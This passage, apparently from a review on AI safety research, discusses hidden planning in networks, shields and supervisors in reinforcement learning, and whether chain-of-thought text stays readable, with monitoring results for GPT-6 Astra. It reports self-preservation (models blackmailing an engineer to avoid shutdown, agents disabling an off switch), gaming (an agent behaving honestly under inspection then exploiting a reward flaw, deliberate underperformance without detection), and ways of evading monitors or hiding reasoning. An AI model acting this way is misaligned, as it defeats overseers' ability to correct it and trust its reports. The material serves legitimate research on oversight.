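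To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second. The model then had to complete a phrase like "Soaring above bathed in a golden" without knowing that it came from a couplet. If the remaining words led up to the rhyme, the model should restore it more often than chance, and all 23 models did. Lines written under the intervention led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. They concluded that even models with a billion parameters plan in this way, though more weakly than larger ones.

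The difference between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the intervention in place, and both influence the rhyme whatever the second line says, so their test might miss a small amount of preparation in the second line. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but a model can pass it by preparing just the last few words, since "bathed in a golden" already makes "light" quite likely. Both results would fit models that often prepare a rhyme a few words ahead but rarely plan a whole line around it.

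The studies also used different standards in the article task. Maar and colleagues looked for any shift between "a" and "an" after an intervention, and found one in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen asked which models reliably choose the right article, a much stricter requirement.

### When a probe finds a plan that the model doesn't use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probes and interventions in 14 models from three families. Ma and Rui gave each model the first line of a couplet and trained probes to predict the rhyme it would write. In the largest model of each family, a probe could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break, on average eight tokens before the rhyme.

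They then used activation patching to see whether the models relied on this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While a model continued one line, they replaced its activations at a single token with those from the other line. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the other line's last word when they patched all layers at once.

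| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 12 billion parameters | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only the larger Gemma model in the table clearly used the information at the line break. The others continued to use information from the last word of the first line. The study used only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the larger Gemma model and the rest is very large. Maar and colleagues also found that intervening at the line break worked well in this model and in an earlier 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

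These results also raise the question of what should count as a hidden plan. A model that looks back at "fright" whenever it needs a rhyme is using a word already visible in the text, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented a particular word, "rabbit", that had not yet been written.

Hanna and Ameisen found an even clearer case of a misleading probe. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals would appear. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that point with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the second animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

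A probe can succeed even when the model has no plan, if the activations contain other useful information. They might represent that the story is set in a garden, which makes a fox more likely than a fish even if the model has not yet chosen an animal. An intervention is better evidence because it tests whether the supposed plan affects what the model writes.

Interventions can also be misleading. Hanna and Ameisen had to make the new rhyme features seven times as strong as usual, and a model's response to such a large change may not reflect its normal behaviour. Ma and Rui note that a model might also react to inserted information that it would otherwise ignore. A failed intervention does not rule out a plan, because the plan may be stored in several places. The Sokoban result is convincing partly because several kinds of evidence support it. The plans improve with thinking time, changing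 them changes the agent's route, and the weights show how the network builds them.

### Does a plan imply a goal?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their Sokoban network is a learned optimizer with its own objective, the kind of system Hubinger and colleagues warned about. The values in its path channels work somewhat like a score for each route, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. The network then favors the route with the higher values.

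This preference differs slightly from the training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions earned more. The network usually picks the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner and it can then suppress the alternatives, not because the path channels measure length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a network can learn a stand-in for part of its reward that works well during training and fails when conditions change.

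It is less clear whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The network favors short routes because of the timing of its search, and doesn't store this preference as a score. Its plans also concern only the boxes on a single board. None of these studies found a network that searches for ways to achieve a lasting goal across different kinds of tasks.

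In language models, planning seems to consist of separate skills. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing a grammatical article and for rhyming, and Maar and colleagues found that rhyming and answering questions rely on different attention heads. A model can therefore plan well in one task and not at all in another.

This may not hold for more advanced models. The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size. They also suggest that ordinary language-model training does little to encourage planning. A model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so the mistake doesn't affect its later predictions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, may encourage planning more.

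The experiments also don't show how many plans a network compares, which matters for the argument that search undermines imperfect checks. Where researchers found alternatives, they found only a few, such as two routes for a box, two lines of play in chess, or "rabbit" and "habit". There may have been more, since they were not trying to count every candidate. In the earlier example of a thousand plans and one check, the risk would fall from 63% to about 2% if the network had only two harmful plans to compare.

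## Does changing the output change the computation?

A rule on outputs can affect a network's internal computation in two ways. It can change the network's later inputs, and therefore its activations, or it can change the weights through training. A check that developers add after training can affect the computation only by changing later inputs.

### Checks added after training

Adding a shield to a trained network does not change the network's weights. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common design in which the shield replaces an unsafe action with a fallback that engineers have proved safe. The fallback may suit the task poorly, so the agent may perform worse.

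The agent can also choose the replacement action itself. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses agents that store an estimated value for each action. If the shield rejects an agent's first choice, the agent's ranking of actions stays the same, and it takes the allowed action with the highest estimate.

A network may receive new information after a block and plan again. If a check keeps the robot in the earlier maze out of square A2, the table program proposes "up" from A1 forever. The search program also keeps proposing "up" until someone adds the blocked square to its list of walls. It then searches the new map the same way as before, finds the six-move route around the pillar, and turns right. A language model working as an agent usually gets such input automatically, because the refusal appears in the text it reads before its next step.

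### Checks during training

A check that operates during training affects what the agent learns. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained with and without shields. In a task where the agent could slip into lava, shielded agents earned high rewards early with few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but its violations continued throughout training. In a second task, an adversary could catch the agent, and only the shielded agent learned to reach the goal. The paper attributes this to the shield letting the agent concentrate on the task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid the adversary. Some of the skill at avoiding danger may therefore belong to the shield rather than the agent.

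What the agent learns depends on which action is credited with the reward. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a flower bed for 3 points, take the path for 2, or wait for 0. A check sends it along the path whenever it tries to cross the bed. The robot crossed the bed a few times before the developers installed the check, so it has an accurate estimate of the points for each option.

| Rule | Value of bed | Value of path | Value of waiting | Robot's choice if the developers remove the rule |
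|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check added after training | 3 | 2 | 0 | bed |
| Check during training, executed action gets the credit | 3 | 2 | 0 | bed |
| Check during training, proposed action gets the credit | 2 | 2 | 0 | bed or path |
| Training penalty of 2 points for crossing the bed | 1 | 2 | 0 | path |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the executed action. This keeps the estimates accurate, but the robot never stops proposing the bed. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues allows the proposed action to get the credit instead, in which case the two routes end up with equal estimates. *RECREG* (2026) trains the agent's main policy with a learning rule that accounts for safety, so the policy doesn't just maximize reward and leave safety to the shield.

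*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses how several learning algorithms respond when a supervisor replaces some of an agent's actions. In one example, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time the environment sends it to the other one so that it experiences both. In simulation, completing the task honestly earns 0 points and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, these actions earn 2 and 3. The agent can also abort, which loses 3 points.

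If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first works out what its policy would do in the simulation and makes the agent abort if the policy would exploit the flaw there. An agent that always chooses reality and completes the task honestly earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 points on average. None of the four algorithms that Langlois and Everitt tested learned to do this. The average rewards in the table are calculated from the rules of the example, assuming no random exploration.

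| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | Tries to do in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

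r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next state, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum covers every action a′, including those that the supervisor would replace. Q-learning therefore learns the best policy for a world with no supervisor. In this example it keeps trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor keeps stopping it.

Sarsa is similar but uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. The "virtual" version uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, so it also ignores the supervisor. The "empirical" version uses the action the agent actually carries out. It learns that entering reality tends to end in an abort, so it chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes. But it doesn't account for the supervisor when it picks its current action, so if the environment sends it to reality anyway, it still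 tries to exploit the flaw.

Evolution strategies try out variations of a whole policy and favour those that earn more reward. They found a policy that behaves honestly in the simulation, passes the supervisor's inspection, and then exploits the flaw when run in reality. Each algorithm's result was the same in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their failed attempts alert the supervisor to a problem with the reward.

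Ignoring a supervisor's interference can help or harm an agent's behavior. In another test, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. But when drinking whisky earned a small reward and made the agent's later moves erratic, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two did not. Developers can make these algorithms account for interference by recording the action the agent proposed instead of the one it carried out. The algorithm then learns to treat the interference as part of the environment.

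The proof that Q-learning ignores the supervisor assumes that the agent repeatedly experiences the result of every action in every state. A shield that blocks every unsafe action violates this assumption. If the agent stores its estimates in a table, its estimate for a blocked action stays at the starting value. If it uses a neural network, that estimate depends on how the network generalizes from other actions.

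These examples have only a few states, and an agent doesn't need internal search to learn the policies in the table. For example, an agent can pass inspection and then exploit the flaw using just three stored responses. The results therefore concern what training rewards, whether or not the trained system searches. Langlois and Everitt also mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter on its actions.

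### Penalties on outputs

A training penalty changes a network's weights but does not determine where in the network they change. Suppose a network scores plans in two stages. An internal search gives plan A a 5 and plan B a 4, and later layers can then adjust these scores. The network chooses A, and developers penalize that choice in training until it chooses B.

| | Search score of A | Later adjustment to A | Final score of A | Final score of B |
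|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Training changes the search | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Training changes the later layers | 5 | −2 | 3 | 4 |

Both changes satisfy the penalty equally well, and a KL penalty would not distinguish them either. But if training changes only the later layers, the search still ranks A first. If an unfamiliar input or further training weakens that change, the network could output A again.

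In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in language models. They trained models first on documents about a specification of how the model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed.

### Chess solutions that Leela finds and drops

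The chess network Leela shows that a network can change its output late in its processing and leave an earlier computation intact. Researchers already knew that Leela uses information about its own follow-up move when it chooses a first move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) investigated whether Leela always plays the move that this look-ahead supports.

They began by reading which move Leela prefers at each of its 15 layers. Normally, only the last layer's activations go through the output step that gives every legal move a probability. To read an earlier layer, Sandmann and colleagues set the contributions of all later layers to zero and applied the output step to what remained. (They kept the rescaling between layers, so that the activations would still fit the output step.)

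The readings made sense as chess. In one puzzle, they favored captures in the early layers and a check at layer 9, and the final output was the winning knight sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues also played the readings against each other. The reading from the input had a rating of 351, those from the middle layers around 1,000, and the full network 2268. Through the middle layers, Leela's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with its final ranking, so the last layers reorder the moves instead of just increasing Leela's confidence in an earlier ranking.

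Leela's later layers sometimes rank moves worse than its middle layers do. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and 8,648 in which a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. They included a puzzle in the second group only if Leela gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. In these puzzles, Leela could therefore find the later winning moves even though it did not play the first.

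In 87.3% of the dropped puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. Leela plays a quiet move (roughly, one without a capture or a check) instead of the winning move 68.3% of the time. Almost half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those take the winning side only two moves.

To test whether Leela dropped these solutions because its look-ahead had failed, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles. As in the solved puzzles, the square where the follow-up move would land had an unusually large effect on the probability of the right first move. In 61.6% of cases, zeroing a single link that carries information back from that square had a larger effect than zeroing the same attention head's 4,095 other links. In one checkmate puzzle, removing this link lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe identified the follow-up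 move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. Part of this difference may come from the positions, since probes on an untrained network also did worse on the dropped puzzles.

This is good evidence that look-ahead still works in these positions, though the network may also find the solutions in other ways. Sandmann and colleagues also examined puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first just before the final layer. Removing the link displaced the right move from first place in only 29.9% of them. Other links may carry some of the same information, or simpler patterns may also lead the network to the move.

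Leela has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues compared its estimates after the right move and after the move Leela chose. The value head rated the right move higher in 97.0% of the dropped puzzles. These estimates were for positions one move later, so they show that Leela can identify the better position once it is on the board, but not that it compared the two when choosing its move.

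In 63.4% of the dropped puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step. The network therefore lost these solutions in its last part, which processes each square separately.

To find out why, they measured how much each layer favours safe play. They used formulas from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, that score features of a position such as the safety of a player's king. For a feature c, a layer's preference is

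Δc = Σ p(m) · [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

where p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the later layers increasingly favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues then changed Leela's activations at layer 13 to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its play. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. It now played the right move in 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 dropped puzzles. Changes in random directions had a much smaller effect.

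This is evidence that a preference for safe play causes Leela to drop many of the solutions. But with the change, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than uncover existing solutions. It probably made Leela more aggressive overall, which helps in puzzles because many of them require a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues don't know exactly how the network implements its preference for safety.

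The training objective did not favor the wrong moves either. Leela learns to imitate the results of a search program, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on the dropped puzzles, it devoted 93.1% of its search to the right move on average. Such positions probably never came up in training. The preference for safe play seems to be useful in ordinary games and to carry over to unusual positions where it is harmful.

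A safety penalty could similarly train the last layers to suppress a forbidden plan while earlier layers continue to find it. But Leela's preference for safe play arose in ordinary chess training, and "safe" here means cautious chess. Nobody had penalized Leela for making sacrifices, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a safety penalty would work this way. Sandmann and colleagues did their detailed experiments on a single network, though they found dropped solutions in several versions of Leela. They point to similar effects in language models, where a correct answer can appear in the middle layers and disappear later because the prompt contains false examples or because the model tends to agree with the user.

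### Training on actions and training on reasons

Developers can train a model on examples that show the right action and on examples that explain why it is right. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, on different examples and measured how often each copy chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

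| Training examples | Approximate size | Bad behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with such discussions | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

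The first set contained about 10,000 examples, and in every one the AI resisted a temptation very similar to those in the test. Training on this set helped surprisingly little. Kutasov and colleagues produced the better examples by giving the model extra instructions that described it as opposed to deception and committed to working openly within established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The resulting examples showed the same good behaviour but more often included an explanation for it.

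The advice examples were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed what to do. They still worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, which was about 28 times the size. In the last step of creating them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of 1%.

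Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, separate from the test. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce bad behaviour in this audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included such dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail in the test but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that direct training can therefore leave problems unsolved while making the test less useful for detecting them.

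Kutasov and colleagues also lowered a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are evidence that training on outputs can change more than a network's surface behaviour. Explanations are outputs, and training on them changed what models did in situations quite unlike the examples. However, Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations. A model that no longer chooses blackmail may have stopped considering it, or it may still consider it and reject it. In one transcript they published, a model trained on advice lists blackmail as its first option, calls it unethical and decides to accept being shut down. The harmful plan still appears in the model's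 reasoning, but the model ranks it differently.

It is less clear whether training carries over this well in general. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their best methods work, and they tested them mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so developers can address the cause of a bad trait instead of only training against its symptoms.

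Test results can be useful even when they generalize poorly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. Some models respected them more often in real use than in comparable tests, but the models that scored better on the tests also tended to behave better in real use.

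## The case for keeping long reasoning in readable text

Training on outputs may leave a harmful plan inside a network, and a check on actions may miss it. Some researchers therefore want to limit how much a network can plan without writing anything down. The design of most current language models already limits this, because long reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer. People or other programs can read that text. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem.

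For each token, a transformer passes activations up through a fixed number of layers, say 60. Each layer can also use activations from earlier tokens, but only those from lower layers. Layer 30 can use what layer 29 computed for an earlier token, but not what layer 50 computed. Only the finished token goes back to the bottom, as part of the next input. So a chain of computation that stays inside the activations can run through at most 60 layers, however long the text gets. If a task needs more steps in a row than that, and there is no shortcut, the model has to write down intermediate results.

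### Counting the hidden steps

The number of layers is only a rough measure, because designs differ in what they do within a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact measure, opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest chain of computation steps a system can run without passing through a readable intermediate such as text.

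One way to count a network's steps is to treat it as a circuit, in which numbers travel along wires between gates. Each gate does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can work at the same time. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, since the circuit can add four pairs, then two pairs, then the last two sums. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

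The example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
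| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9.

Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one. Without a size limit, a huge lookup table could replace any circuit. For a function of 100 yes-or-no inputs, a circuit could store all 2¹⁰⁰ answers (about 10³⁰) and look up the right one in roughly 100 steps, even if the original network needed a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit the circuit's size to a polynomial in the number of weights, such as its square or cube.

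The last step is to mark which points in the circuit people can read, which for a language model are usually the tokens. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning runs 1,000 passes in a row, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass.

No formal test determines whether a point is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether someone who sees only that point can answer questions about the model's reasoning. One can also look at what training rewarded. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people will probably keep its ordinary meaning, unless later training strongly rewards using it differently.

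They calculated the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 62 | 11,662 |

These are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable. The length of the text hardly affects them. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length adds only 8.

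### Why planning should need depth

Consider an agent that has to plan when its actions have uncertain results. Let V_t(s) be the highest average reward it can still collect from state s at step t. Then

V_t(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V_(t+1)(s′) ]

where r is the immediate reward and p is the probability of each next state s′. The standard method starts at the last step and works backwards. It can handle all the states at once, but it can't start on one step before it has finished the step after it. With 1,024 states and four actions, each step has a depth of 1 for multiplying, 10 for adding, 1 for including the reward and 2 for finding the best action. That makes 14, so a plan of 100 steps has a depth of 1,400.

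We have good reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid this long chain. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that if very shallow circuits of reasonable size could solve every planning problem of this kind, they could solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists think that is impossible, though nobody has proved it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass.

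A network could still do some planning without writing out its reasoning. The bound for even the smallest Gemma model is above 1,400, so depth alone doesn't rule out a hundred-step plan in that model. But a network would probably use its depth much less efficiently than a circuit built for planning. If each layer completed one step of the method, 26 layers would give a 26-step plan. The planning that researchers have found in language models, such as preparing a rhyme, is much shorter than that.

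### A version that developers can apply before training

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants AI companies to report the depth of their models. For this purpose, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replace the judgement about what is readable with rules that a developer can apply before training starts. Text counts as readable under three conditions:

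1. The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, which can include computer code and images.
2. Developers have not added new symbols without a human meaning.
3. They have not altered the model so that it uses the text to carry some other kind of data, such as encoded activations.

Their gates are also more powerful, since each can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. A circuit may have up to 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d (the number of activations per token in each layer) and text length S, they give a rule of thumb:

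depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a length of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷) has a depth of about

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

If the same model reasoned for 1,000 steps in its activations instead of in text, the depth would be about 5.2 million.

Making an ordinary transformer bigger has much less effect. Doubling the width of this model adds only 240 to its depth. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if past trends continue, the depth of standard models will double every three to four years. Among openly available models with a written chain of thought, they found none with a depth above 17,000.

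Depths calculated by the two methods are not comparable. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure, mainly because a single gate in the Sheffield method can replace several simpler ones.

The measure can also overstate how much hidden reasoning a model could do. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of the 61 layers runs two long rescaling procedures, which each add about 100 to the measure, or about 12,200 in total. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

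### Designs with more room for hidden reasoning

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as an ordinary model with 120 layers, so a little looping makes only a moderate difference. Looping adds hidden computation per token, as a larger model would, but as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, it doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning.

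A transformer stores activations from earlier tokens for later use. In one variant, the first loop for a new token can use what the last loop computed for the previous token. This removes the per-token limit on the hidden chain, which can continue from one token to the next. The chain's possible length grows with the length of the text, even if the text is meaningless filler.

In COCONUT, a design for continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations straight back into its first layer instead of choosing a token, so each step adds the depth of another full pass. A model could also save activations in long-term memory, read and process them in a later session, and save the result, so that the depth has no fixed limit.

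| Version of the 60-layer model | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard, with 1,000 tokens of written reasoning | 5,160 |
| Looped, running all layers four times per token | 20,640 |
| Continuous latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | 5,160,000 |
| Long-term memory made of activations | no fixed limit |

Developers have a reason to try such designs, because writing a token discards most of what the model has computed. One token from Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144 carries at most 18 bits, while a list of 8,192 activations at 16 bits each can hold 131,072 bits. But models already reason well in the language they learned from people, and finding something better may take a lot of training.

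### A model that revises a whole page at once

Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much the result can depend on what counts as readable. Instead of writing from left to right, it starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. From one revision to the next, it passes on its current draft and, for each position, a list of numbers

s = Σ p(v) · e(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v at that position, and e(v) is the list of numbers that represents v inside the model. If the model splits its probability between "cat" and "dog", s is a blend of e("cat") and e("dog").

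Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the depth both ways. If the states between revisions are unreadable, it is at most 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure of 21,235 for the sister model that writes from left to right. If they are readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The larger figure assumes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the depth to about a third.)

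Engels and colleagues tested which figure is more realistic by removing from the blends the information about every token with a probability below 3%. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at that position or nearby. The model therefore seems to pass on mostly guesses about its final text.

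Sheffield and colleagues still count these states as unreadable, because no human text contains blends of words. They also expect methods for interpreting such states to work less well as models grow. The two groups disagree less than it might seem, because Engels and colleagues measured one finished model and warn that their result may not hold for future models, especially after heavy reinforcement learning. Such a measurement can't support a rule that developers apply before training.

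Readable drafts are also useful only if someone keeps them. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs the model put the 3 in its draft, used it to work out the next numbers and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 appeared only in the draft.

### Many plans at once

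A limit on depth restricts how many steps a network can do in a row, but not how many it can do at the same time. Suppose scoring one plan takes 2,000 steps in a row. A wide enough network can score 1,000 plans in parallel in the same 2,000 steps. It can then find the best by comparing plans in pairs and keeping the better of each pair until one is left, which adds only 10 steps for 1,000 plans and 20 for a million. So in principle, a network could compare 1,000 plans and submit the best one that a check will miss, all in a single pass.

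Some tasks that seem to need a long chain of steps have shortcuts. To find out whether a route connects two squares of a maze, a program could search one move at a time. It could also find all pairs of squares within two moves of each other, combine these to find the pairs within four moves, then eight, and so on. Ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 moves. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve this type of problem if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Nobody knows of such a shortcut for the planning problems with uncertain results.

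Sheffield and colleagues accept that a model can consider many strategies in parallel. They argue that the most worrying projects, such as secretly running an unauthorised copy of an AI inside a company, would still require the model to develop one strategy and revise it repeatedly. This seems plausible for projects that meet unexpected obstacles, but it is less reassuring about a single harmful action that is easy to think of.

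### Plans worked out in training

A network also doesn't have to work out a plan just before using it. Like the table program in the earlier maze, it can rely on work done beforehand. Training does that work over an enormous number of steps in a row. The limit on circuit size means the network can't store an answer for every possible input, but it can do a lot with good rules of thumb for the situations it is likely to meet.

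Sheffield and colleagues exclude training from their measure of depth, because including it would give every model an enormous depth. But they see a risk when developers train a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one. The shallow model might pick up skills it could not have worked out on its own, including how to hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text. They suggest that companies disclose this kind of training.

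Developers can also train a model to do in one pass what previously took several written steps. The maximum depth of a pass stays the same, but the model uses more of it, and less of the reasoning appears in the text.

### When the text doesn't reflect the reasoning

Even when a task forces a model to write something down, the words might not mean what they appear to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in principle hide a message in ordinary text so well that no efficient test detects it, and they expect that developers could train a model to do this. But they also cite experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models given tasks that required a chain of thought struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor.

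Researchers can look for hidden meanings by rewording the chain of thought and letting the model continue from the new version. If the model relied on a code in the choice of words, its performance should drop. But rewording can also hurt performance when there is no code, for example by removing a word that expressed doubt.

Redwood's measure still counts a model's chain of thought as readable if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish, because the rules depend on how developers built the model rather than how it turned out. Sheffield and colleagues chose these rules so that developers could calculate the measure in advance, and they recommend testing separately whether people can still follow the text.

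### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made these questions pressing in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's chain of thought is substantially less useful for detecting bad behaviour than that of earlier models. In the tests behind this finding, a second model reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether it cheated on a coding task.

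Most of the decline comes from shorter chains of thought that leave out the evidence. Astra also writes an empty or nearly empty chain of thought more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In several tests, the difference between the models largely disappears when their chains of thought are equally long, but in others it remains. For example, when testers changed some health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change.

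Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. The system card cites evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the tasks it can complete this way are now about ten times longer. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. But it did not seem able to hide reasoning it needed inside text about something else, so OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in OpenAI's other tests, Astra was more likely to respect safety restrictions.

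The role of Astra's architecture is disputed. The press reported in September that Astra uses looped layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded in a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* that the depth of its computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. That would be a large increase by the standards of ordinary transformers, but tiny compared with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning.

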